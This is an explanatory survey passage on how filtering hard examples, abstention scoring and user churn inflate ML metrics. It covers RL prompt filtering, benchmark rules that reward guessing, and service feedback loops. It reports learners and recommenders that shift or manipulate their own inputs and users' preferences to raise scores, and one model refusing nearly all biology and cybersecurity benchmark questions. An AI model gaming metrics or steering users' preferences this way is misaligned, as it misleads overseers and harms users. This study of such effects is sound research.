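An example can have a high loss because its label is wrong, or because it is correct but unusual. Designers who filter data by loss usually want to remove the mislabelled examples, but they can't identify them from the loss alone. Suppose a dataset has 950 photos of common animals with a loss of 0.3 each. It also has 30 correctly labelled photos of a rare species and 20 mislabelled photos, all with a loss of 2. A cutoff of 1 removes all 50 high-loss photos, which lowers the average loss from 0.385 to 0.3 but leaves the model no photos of the rare species to learn from.

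A loss filter always fails the check from the first section, because it would have kept any of these photos if the model had done well on it. A person who inspected the labels without seeing the losses would remove the 20 mislabelled photos and keep the other 30.

The example doesn't show how often real loss filters remove rare groups, and there is little direct evidence on that. Reinforcement learning offers better data on the related question of what happens when a training method filters by difficulty.

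### Prompts that give no training signal

Developers train many language models to reason by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, called a prompt, and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In a widely used method called GRPO, the size and direction of this push is the answer's advantage:

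advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The group here is the set of answers to one prompt. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this by training on 190 maths problems, each of which a model had answered correctly in all of 512 attempts or in none. The reward signal vanished, and most of the remaining adjustment came from a penalty for moving away from the original model.

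If a model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G answers will be all correct or all wrong, and therefore useless, with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a small model solved 0.08% of grade-school maths questions. With eight answers per question, 99.4% of the groups would be entirely wrong, so a run of 6,400 groups would yield about 40 useful ones. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3% and the share of useful groups to 80%.

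*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a filter called dynamic sampling. It draws more prompts than a training batch needs, discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. The discarded prompts would have contributed nothing to that training step. Without the filter, each batch contains fewer useful prompts as the model learns to answer more of the prompts correctly every time, and each update becomes noisier.

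Adding the filter raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any of the paper's techniques, though the filter was added last and might have contributed a different amount if it had been added first. Yu and colleagues found that the filter hardly affected total training time, because the model needed fewer steps. Generating answers and then discarding them can still take a lot of computation. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) had to generate up to 3 to 9 times as many samples per batch. *LEEPS* (2026) tries to avoid this extra computation by predicting which prompts will be useful before the model answers them.

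*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, found that training with the filter gave lower accuracy after about step 75 than training without it. The paper says this is because the filter can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave the inferior ones. But the rule in *DAPO* keeps or drops all the answers to a prompt together, so the cause is unclear.

### Accuracy on the filtered batches

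With eight answers per prompt, every prompt that passes the filter has between one and seven right answers. Accuracy on the filtered batches therefore lies between 12.5% and 87.5%, however good or bad the model is. A prompt that the model solves 1% of the time averages about 13% accuracy in the batches where it appears, because most of the failures were in groups that the filter discarded.

Accuracy on the filtered batches can also hide progress. Suppose a model always solves 300 of 1,000 prompts, never solves 400, and solves the other 300 half the time. Its accuracy on the dataset is 45%. After more training, it always solves 500, never solves 300, and solves 200 half the time, so its accuracy rises to 60%. The filtered batches consist almost entirely of prompts it solves half the time, so accuracy on them stays at about 50%.

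Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, which studies how fast a model learns hard prompts. A prompt stops contributing once all its answers earn the same reward, so the prompts represented late in training may have differed from those represented earlier. They therefore compared rates of improvement instead of final average reward, although a trend fitted to a changing set of prompts can have the same problem. Scoring the model on a fixed list of separate questions avoids it. Yu and colleagues did this with AIME and found that the final reward in training often had little correlation with accuracy on separate questions, which they attribute to overfitting.

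The filter also changes averages within the training signal. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning from Hard Prompts* that it multiplies the average advantage of right answers by 1/(1 − p^(G−1)) and that of wrong answers by 1/(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)). For a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time (p = 0.1), with groups of eight (G = 8), these factors are 1.00 and 1.92. Gan and colleagues conclude that the filter pushes the model to avoid its observed mistakes when it should build on its rare successes.

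But the near doubling of the average penalty on wrong answers is a composition effect. The filter removed the wrong answers whose penalty was zero and didn't change the advantage of any answer it kept. In every remaining group, the positive and negative advantages still add up to zero.

The remedy Gan and colleagues propose may still be a good one. It doubles the advantage of right answers on prompts where fewer than half the answers were right. Across seven maths benchmarks, it beat *DAPO* and two other methods by about 5% in average accuracy. This suggests that rare successes deserve extra weight, but not that the filter was the reason they had too little.

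### Prompts the model has never solved

Dynamic sampling discards prompts that the model always solves, from which it has little left to learn. It also discards prompts that the model never solves, which may be exactly the ones its developers want it to learn to solve. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this concentrates training on a narrow range of medium-difficulty prompts, and it gives the model more attempts at hard prompts so that some attempts succeed.

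Many prompts that look unsolvable are ones the model failed by chance. If a model solves a prompt 10% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 43% of the time. Chakma and colleagues checked 218 hard maths problems that an earlier method had excluded for earning no reward in at least one of five training runs. The model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 later attempts. Two lists of hard problems based on 8 to 16 attempts per problem overlapped by only 63 to 73%, and an overlap of 90% would take an estimated 242 attempts. This matters most for filters that run once, before training, because they remove a prompt permanently, while dynamic sampling can draw it again later.

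In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that when a model was about to solve a prompt for the first time, its failed answers tended to show more uncertainty near the beginning, where several next words were plausible. Their method penalizes these failures more heavily than others because, they reason, the model is easier to redirect where it still has alternatives. It raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 10 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 points on AIME 2025. Each competition has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to three problems and two. A first success can also be due to luck. In one set of runs, about 120 training prompts went from unsolved to solved, but 116 went the other way.

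Another approach is to show the model how to solve the problem. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) trains it on correct solutions from a second model, the teacher, for prompts where all its own answers were wrong. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compared four ways of using such prompts. Two rely on a teacher's solutions, and two adjust the penalties on failed answers. The paper's own method, which changes the prompt instead, did better than all four, but researchers testing their own method may favor it.

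### Declining to answer

After training, a model can leave out hard examples by abstaining, which means not answering them. Researchers call this selective prediction. Coverage is the share of examples that the model answers.

Suppose a model attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 50 right. Its coverage is 60%, and its accuracy is 83% on the questions it attempted but 50% on all 100. Someone who reads only "83% accurate" might expect 83 right answers from the next 100 questions.

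A model usually abstains when its confidence is below some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, and if more confident answers tend to be correct more often, it also raises the error rate among answered items. Plotting this error rate against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The table extends the example to five thresholds.

| Questions answered | Right | Error among answered | Right, as a share of all 100 | Right minus wrong | F-score |
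|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 5% | 19% | 18 | 32% |
| 40 | 36 | 10% | 36% | 32 | 51% |
| 60 | 50 | 17% | 50% | 40 | 63% |
| 80 | 58 | 28% | 58% | 36 | 64% |
| 100 | 62 | 38% | 62% | 24 | 62% |

All five rows describe the same model, so comparing one model's 5% error with another's 17% means little unless both have the same coverage.

Abstention can also raise average accuracy over all answers while lowering accuracy on a smaller group. Suppose a classifier labels 900 common photos and 100 rare ones, and gets 855 and 60 of them right, which is 91.5% overall. It then abstains on the 100 photos where it is least confident. These include 60 common photos, of which it had 30 right, and 40 rare photos, of which it also had 30 right. Accuracy on the remaining photos rises to 95%, but accuracy on the rare ones among them falls from 60% to 50%, because the classifier was confident in most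 of its mistakes on rare photos and less confident in many of its right answers.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstention generally improved average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups. Abstention worked well for models that were equally accurate on all groups before they abstained. This is the nearest evidence on whether filtering by difficulty hurts rare groups, but it isn't direct evidence about training. A loss filter compares each output with the correct label, so it would remove the confident mistakes that a confidence threshold keeps.

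### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

Each scoring rule in the table favours a different threshold. The model looks best on error among answered items when it answers 20 questions, on right minus wrong when it answers 60, on the F-score when it answers 80, and on the share of all questions when it answers every one.

*SimpleQA Verified* by Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), a set of 1,000 short factual questions, uses the F-score as its main metric. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempts that were correct. With c correct answers, a attempts and n questions, it equals 2c/(n + a). One more answer with probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so guessing helps whenever p is more than half the current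 F-score. This encourages weaker models to guess more, because a model that scores 20% gains from guesses with better than a 10% chance of being right, while a model that scores 60% needs better than a 30% chance.

*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions, instead subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and divides by the number of questions. An abstention counts as zero, so guessing raises the expected score only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out that a model that never answered would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 models they tested, because only three gave more right answers than wrong ones.

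A model that declined to answer every question would now rank much lower. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the version launched in October 2026, with a score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68%, but scores only 46, which implies that it answers about 22% incorrectly.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The figures above imply a rate of about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. On its own, this rate is as easy to game as accuracy among attempts, because a model that always abstains gets a perfect 0%. On the leaderboard for the first version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It is a tiny model that presumably abstained on nearly every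 question.

Reporting the abstention rate alongside the score makes it harder to hide that hard examples were left out. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) measures accuracy among answered questions and advises readers to interpret it alongside the abstention rate. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, plots how often a model abstains when it can't give the right answer against its F-score. Most of the open models it used for comparison, and two of the three frontier models, guessed on almost every question they couldn't answer correctly.

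Some benchmarks include unanswerable questions, for which abstaining is correct. *TIAR* (2026) uses one of these, AbstentionBench, whose main metric combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. If half the questions were unanswerable, a model that always abstained would score 50% on the first and 100% on the second, for a combined score of 67%. *TIAR* therefore reports accuracy separately.

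All these scores depend on what the grader counts as an answer. Haas and colleagues had a grading model mark the same responses ten times and found that its marks for hedged replies often differed between runs. One such reply, to a question about how many years a television character had held a job, said that the show gives no exact number but makes clear it was a very long time. A reply like this lowers the share of attempts that were correct if the grader marks it wrong, but is excluded from that share if the grader marks it as not attempted.

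Refusals on safety grounds raise a similar problem. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions that the testing company Vals AI gave it. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place. Vals AI published two sets of scores. One included the older model's answers and is closer to what a user of the service would get. The other counted every refusal as a failure and is closer to what the newer model does by itself.

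### Why counting abstentions as errors encourages guessing

Most benchmarks use none of these rules and report only the share of questions answered correctly. A model can't raise this figure by abstaining, so answering only the easiest question doesn't help. But "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models still state falsehoods confidently. They compare models to students who guess in an exam because a blank answer earns no marks.

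The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives the formal argument. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns p on average. Some answer always has a chance above zero of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice. If a wrong answer loses L points instead, guessing earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

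Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of the original SimpleQA, first with no mention of scoring and then with an instruction to guess if unsure.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

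In the first comparison, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on the usual measure, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher. Only about 9% of its additional answers were right, so abstaining had been sensible unless a wrong answer was hardly worse than no answer.

The same scoring can discourage developers from fixing the problem. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple precaution in which four leading models each generated two answers and abstained if the answers disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's share of right answers from 71% to 61%, but raised its average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when 1 point was subtracted for each wrong answer. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the precaution for all four models. Only one of the ten popular evaluations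 the paper reviews gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

This shows that the incentive is present, in Krueger and colleagues' sense of the word, but not how much of the guessing it causes. The link is most direct when developers also train on benchmark questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. When reinforcement learning uses its answers to assign rewards, a response without the right number earns zero, whether it is wrong or an honest abstention.

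Heavy penalties create the opposite problem. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though their instructions stated the scoring, so a useless model that never answered would have beaten them. The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake does, and a wrong guess about an acronym does much less harm than one about the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the scoring rule stated in each question. With the rules stated, the precaution improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. When errors carried no penalty, the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely specify how sure they want a model to be.

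Developers can also reward abstention during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Such a reward also changes which prompts dynamic sampling would discard. If a model gives five wrong answers to a prompt and abstains three times, the rewards differ, so the prompt stays in the batch and the model learns to abstain on it. If the model later abstains all eight times, the rewards are equal again and the filter drops the prompt. The prompt then no longer trains the model to attempt the problem, even if the model could have learned to solve it.

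## Services whose badly served users leave

When badly served users leave an online service, its scores can change much as they do when a loss filter drops the examples on which a model does worst. If a speech recognizer keeps making errors on unusual accents, some people with those accents stop using it. The company then retrains it on recordings from its current users, which include fewer of those accents. The next version makes even more errors on them, so more people leave. Meanwhile, the average accuracy over current users can rise with every version.

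The loop requires only that people tend to leave services that work badly for them and that training neglects small groups. Nobody has to exclude users deliberately, the way a surgeon might turn away very sick patients to protect a survival rate. Training to minimize average loss often neglects small groups because they contribute little to the average. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that training on everybody can produce nearly the same model as ignoring the features specific to the minority, and that learning those features takes extra training.

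### One round of the loop

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, turned the loop into equations. The users belong to several groups, but the training algorithm doesn't know who belongs to which. In each round, every user tries the current model and either stays or leaves, and new users arrive. For group k,

users next round = users now × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

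Here Rₖ is the group's average loss, and bₖ is the constant number of newcomers each round. The retention function ν gives the fraction of the group that stays, and it falls as the loss rises. A group's share is its number of users divided by the total. After each round, the company retrains the model to minimize the average loss over its current users.

In the paper's simplest example, the model is a single number that applies to everybody. It could set, for instance, how formal a service's suggested replies are. Half the users want a setting of +1 (formal) and half want −1 (casual), and each user's loss is the squared distance between the actual setting and the one they want. The average loss is lowest when the setting is the mean of what current users want. With equal groups, that mean is 0 and every user has a loss of 1. Hashimoto and colleagues use the retention function e^(−loss), under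 which 37% of these users stay each round. If 632 newcomers of each kind arrive every round, the service keeps 1,000 users of each kind.

Now suppose that by chance it has 1,100 formal users and 900 casual ones. The best setting on average is (1,100 − 900)/2,000 = 0.1.

| | Formal users | Casual users |
|---|---|---|
| Users now | 1,100 | 900 |
| Loss at a setting of 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| Share who stay | 44.5% | 29.8% |
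| Users who stay | 489 | 268 |
| Newcomers | 632 | 632 |
| Users next round | 1,121 | 900 |
| Loss after retraining | 0.79 | 1.23 |

The gap between the groups has grown from 200 users to 221, so retraining moves the setting to 0.109, further from what casual users want. The average loss over current users falls from 0.990 to 0.988. As long as the gap is small, it grows by about 10% a round and doubles in about seven rounds.

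When 90% of the users are formal, the setting is 0.8 and the average loss is 0.36, down from the original 1. Formal users are better off, with a loss of 0.04, but casual users have a loss of 3.24. If the two groups still had equal shares, the average would be 1.64, so the composition effect accounts for more than the whole improvement.

### Why a fair start may not last

If the two groups were exactly equal, the service would stay at 0. But in practice the numbers fluctuate, and in this example any small gap grows, so the fair starting point is unstable.

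Hashimoto and colleagues showed that the fair point is unstable when one quantity exceeds another. The first quantity measures how much retraining shifts loss from one group to another when the groups' shares change. The second depends on how many users leave and how strongly that number responds to the loss. In the example, the first is 4 and the second is about 3.4, so the fair point is unstable.

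The loop is most dangerous when a service keeps enough users for past gaps to accumulate, so faster departures don't always make it worse. If the retention function were e^(−2 × loss), then at the fair point only 14% of users would stay. Most users in each round would be newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from each group, and a small gap would shrink by about a third each round.

Some loss functions make a fair point unstable under any retention function. If a user's loss is the distance (not squared) from the setting they want, the setting with the lowest average loss jumps to +1 as soon as formal users outnumber casual ones by one.

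The groups' needs don't have to be as opposed as in this example. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier with two equal groups, each gaining 1,000 newcomers a round. Training at first found a dividing line that worked well for both groups. A line fitted to one group alone would have been slightly better for that group but no better than chance for the other. Random fluctuations gave one group a small lead, and retraining shifted the line in its favor. In most runs, accuracy for the other group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. In an illustrative run, that group had almost disappeared after 500.

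### Giving more weight to high losses

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimization as a remedy. Training minimizes the highest average loss that reweighting the current users could produce within certain limits, instead of their ordinary average loss. The designer guesses what share of users the smallest group needing protection makes up, then sets the limits wide enough to allow a reweighting that counts only that group. If the highest average is low, the group's own average loss must be low too, so the designer doesn't need to know who is in the group.

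In practice, the method sets a threshold, ignores every example whose loss is below it, and squares the amount by which each other loss exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.8, the four losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 3 from the previous section contribute 0, 0, 0.01 and 4.84, so training concentrates almost entirely on the fourth example. Self-paced learning does roughly the reverse, since it drops the examples above its threshold.

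In the classifier simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80% where ordinary training had let one group collapse. Even when a group made up only 1% of users, its accuracy was about 75%.

Protecting the worst-served group can make the majority much worse off. When 90% of users want formal replies, the best setting for the worst-served group is 0. Moving from 0.8 to 0 cuts the casual users' loss from 3.24 to 1, but raises the formal users' loss from 0.04 to 1 and the overall average from 0.36 to 1. Hashimoto and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair society does as well as possible by its worst-off members. They acknowledge that their method is open to the same objections as that view, including that it is extremely averse to risk.

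The method also gives more weight to mislabelled examples, because they too tend to have high losses. An attacker could exploit this by submitting bad data that looks like it comes from a minority. The method can protect the wrong people, such as a few unlucky members of a group that does well on average. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the groups it protects may not be those that have suffered discrimination.

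Their guarantee that a minority will not shrink over time holds only if the worst-case loss stays below a level that depends on users' retention function, which a company rarely knows.

### A test with autocomplete

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea on people. They used 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English, to build autocomplete systems, which suggest the next word as someone types. They varied the share of African-American English in the training data from 10% to 90% in five steps. For each mix, they trained one system to minimize average loss and another with their own method.

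The researchers tested the resulting ten systems on 1,000 crowd workers. Each worker used one system to copy out ten tweets in one of the dialects, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers in their equations to simulate what would happen to the two groups over time. For the minority, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for users of Standard American English.

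The workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference the training loss did not capture. A low loss therefore predicts only imperfectly who will stay, even though the method relies on it.

The experiment is good evidence that the training method affects how satisfied people are, but weaker evidence about whether they leave, because nobody left. A worker who says they would stop using a system might keep using it, and the workers were copying tweets in a dialect that may not have been their own. The long-run decline of a group is derived entirely from the equations.

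### Fairness rules that make the loop worse

A company that does know which group each user belongs to could impose a fairness rule. But Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) found in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that several popular rules can drive a group out.

In their model, a decision-maker accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold, and can set a separate threshold for each of two groups. Without a fairness rule, it would choose the most accurate threshold for each group, and the groups' sizes wouldn't matter. But a fairness rule can tie the two thresholds together. Zhang and colleagues study three rules that do:

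- Both groups have the same threshold.
- The decision-maker accepts the same share of each group.
- It accepts the same share of the unqualified people in each group.

Under any of these rules, raising one threshold means raising the other, so the decision-maker has to compromise between the two groups. The compromise with the lowest average loss is closer to what suits the larger group. The smaller group gets less accurate decisions, so more of its members leave, and the compromise moves further from what suits those who remain. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a group whose share starts to fall will keep losing share.

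The groups' shares of users eventually settle at levels that depend on arrivals and retention. If both groups gain the same number of newcomers each round, but one keeps 90% of its users and the other keeps 60%, the first will end up four times as large.

A fourth rule, which requires the average loss to be the same in both groups, avoids this when people leave because of errors, since both groups then leave at the same rate. In simulations with artificial data, it kept each group's share of users in line with its share of arrivals. Under the other three rules, one group came to dominate even when the other had more newcomers. Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on US census income data, but they again simulated the departures.

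Equalizing losses won't help if people leave for another reason. Loan applicants, for example, may leave because the lender rejected them, even if the decision was accurate. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers to equalize whatever drives people away, which requires knowing what that is. Also, if one group is harder to classify even with its best threshold, the only way to equalize losses is to level down by making worse decisions about the other group.

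### Users who move to a rival service

In these models, people who leave simply disappear. In reality, many of them go to a competitor, which may suit them better.

*Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (Su and Dean, 2024) models a market in which users usually pick the service with the lowest loss for them and sometimes pick at random. Only the chosen service sees a user's data, and it adjusts its model after each user. Su and Dean tested this on Alabama census records, with each service predicting whether a person was employed. As the number of services grew, their average accuracy on their own users rose, while their accuracy on the whole population fell.

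The departures helped users when they nearly always chose the best service. Their average loss was then lower than if every service had trained on everyone's data, because each service could specialize. Sharing the data worked better when users often chose at random. A service's score can therefore rise while its former users are better off elsewhere.

Specialization works less well when people choose services out of habit. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) give each user a favourite service, which the user picks with probability τ regardless of quality. Otherwise the user picks the service with the lowest loss. Narang and colleagues prove that when τ is at least one half, there are markets in which a service ends up with an arbitrarily high loss over the whole population, even though a single model could serve everyone well. In the market they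 construct, that service makes no errors on the users who favour it. They call this the overspecialization trap. The service attracts few other users because it serves them badly, and without their data it can't learn to serve them better.

The proposed remedy is for the service to query its rivals. It samples inputs from the whole population, collects the rivals' predictions and trains on them along with its own users' data. In a test with five services and the Alabama census data, this raised one service's accuracy on the whole population from about 60% to about 78%, within one percentage point of a model trained on everyone's data. About 50 queries were enough for most of the gain.

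The remedy needs rivals who give good answers and a way to sample inputs from non-customers. The test's preferences were also artificial, since the researchers sorted the census records into clusters and assigned each cluster a favourite service. But the test shows why a service should check its model on people outside its user base, since the trapped service would have looked fine on its own users.

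### When a learner seeks easier users

So far, training has driven users away only as a side effect. Each update reduces the loss on current users without accounting for who the users will be next. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to drive users away is present but hidden. They call a change that a learner causes in its own future inputs "auto-induced distributional shift", and they asked what would lead a learner to seek such changes.

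In one of their two tests, described in the first section, population-based training taught programs to make a worse prediction now so that a later task would be easier. The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move, and its reward depends on both moves.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |
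| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always gains the learner half a point now and loses it a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect every time. Cooperation is the worse behaviour here, because it means the learner is giving up reward now to improve its next situation. A recommender would do something similar if it accepted worse results today to drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

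Ordinary learners almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added meta-learning, an outer loop that adjusts or selects learners according to how well they do. Cooperation became common when the outer loop was population-based training, especially when the population was large and the training often overwrote the weakest learners.

This happened even when the outer loop compared the learners after every round and so never measured more than one round at a time. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because cooperation is correlated across rounds. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be higher and the outer loop copies it, without any part of the system having to plan ahead.

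Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, can pick up the same correlation without an outer loop. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. A designer who wants a short-sighted learner can't assume that this setting will produce one.

### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a site that recommends news articles. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they don't. Seeing an article also increases their interest in its topic. The recommender's score is how accurately it predicts clicks.

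Recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner, but they also changed the mix of users faster, and changed users' interests faster and by more in total. The site typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

Every recommender in the simulation was bound to change its users somewhat, because recommendations affect who returns. The evidence that the outer loop, population-based training, added to this change comes from comparing recommenders with equal accuracy. Recommenders trained this way changed their users more than ordinary ones did when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive.

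In the first section, the company that keeps only updates that raise its mean rating is also running an outer loop, but the simulation's rules are too simple to show how strong the effect would be on a real site.

### Swapping learners between environments

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues tried running several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and swapping the learners between copies after every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, another learner gets the benefit. Sacrificing current reward then no longer helps a learner outscore the others, so the outer loop is less likely to copy learners that do this.

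Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was small populations with very frequent selection, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

On the simulated news site, however, swapping did not work well. Removing an incentive doesn't necessarily prevent a behaviour, and even recommenders without an outer loop changed their users there. Swapping also assumes that the copies don't affect each other, which would be hard to ensure on a real site whose users talk to one another. Another approach, path-specific objectives, is meant to give a learner no credit for gains that come through changes in its users.

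### Changing what users want

The simulated news site combined two effects that call for different safeguards. A recommender can raise its score by losing users who are hard to please, or by making users easier to please. Nobody leaves in the second case, so counting every original user would not reveal the change. In the three-part split of a mean, the entire gain would appear among the stayers, as though the service had improved.

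Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied this second effect in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. They compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximized immediate engagement, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time. Some preferences made users more predictable and therefore easier to engage. The long-term recommender steered users strongly towards one of these preferences, and the short-sighted one did so less strongly.

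To find out whether this was an improvement, Carroll and colleagues scored the same recommendations against three sets of preferences: those people had at the time, those they had initially, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Higher scores are better.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
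|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender was the best of the three by the standard measure and the worst by the other two. The last row shows a version trained on all three scores. It scored far better when judged by the users' initial preferences, but its engagement was 30% lower than without the penalty and slightly lower than the short-sighted recommender's.

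A company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. Its estimates were sometimes far off. For example, it estimated the unpenalized long-term recommender's total across the three scores at 8.91, when the true total was 6.33. But it still ranked the penalized version higher, and recommenders trained on its predictions showed the same pattern.

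People often change their tastes for good reasons, such as discovering a kind of music they had never heard, and the penalty on change discourages this too. A record of departures doesn't have this drawback. Carroll and colleagues say that keeping preferences fixed isn't the goal, and they treat random recommendations only as a rough stand-in for how tastes would develop naturally. They also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, which some real services may not do.

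### Evidence from services in use

Simulations show that the loop can happen. None of the following studies shows that it has happened on a real service, because none separates the effect of departures on the service's score from the effect of better recommendations or answers.

The closest study is *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which uses about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. It defines niche listeners as people with at least 70% of their interactions on less popular items, and mainstream listeners as those with at least 70% on popular ones. Close to half of the niche listeners left, defined as going 30 days without any activity, compared with a quarter of the mainstream listeners.

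At these rates, if 800 mainstream listeners rate a service 8 and 200 niche listeners rate it 5, departures alone would raise its mean rating from 7.4 to about 7.6.

But the study doesn't report such a rise or establish why people left. The people who left tended to click on items lower in the list, which fits the idea that the top recommendations suited them badly. Niche listeners might also differ in other ways, for example by subscribing to several services and dropping them more readily.

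Shashidhar and colleagues also built a model in which users return more often after a good recommendation and less often after a bad one. If the mainstream share of users is above a certain threshold, the niche group eventually disappears. In one simulation the threshold was 35%, so the service lost its niche users when half of the users were mainstream, but kept both groups when only a quarter were. The threshold can also change over time. In another simulation, both groups grew until the threshold fell below the mainstream share, and then the niche users began to leave. Early retention figures may therefore be a poor guide to later retention.

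When the researchers fitted this model to the music data, it predicted that niche users would disappear. They regard this as concrete evidence that the model captures what happens on real services. That claim seems too strong, because the assumption that bad recommendations drive people away is built into the model.

A disparity between groups can also shrink for reasons other than badly served users leaving. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) examines a platform where drivers post listings and collect reviews, and where a disparity between minority drivers and others shrank. Minority drivers who were doing badly could have quit, so the researchers went back to the drivers' profiles in December 2018 to see who had received new reviews. Minority drivers as a whole were more likely than others to have stayed active, and there was no sign that new minority drivers quit more often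 than other new drivers. Departures therefore probably don't explain the smaller disparity.

A chatbot's mix of requests can change even if every user stays. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points this out for live A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a model to different users and compares the results. Suppose a chatbot succeeds at 90% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones. If half of all requests are easy, its overall success rate is 65%. If users then learn to make fewer hard requests, and the easy share grows to 70%, the rate rises to 75% with no change in the model.

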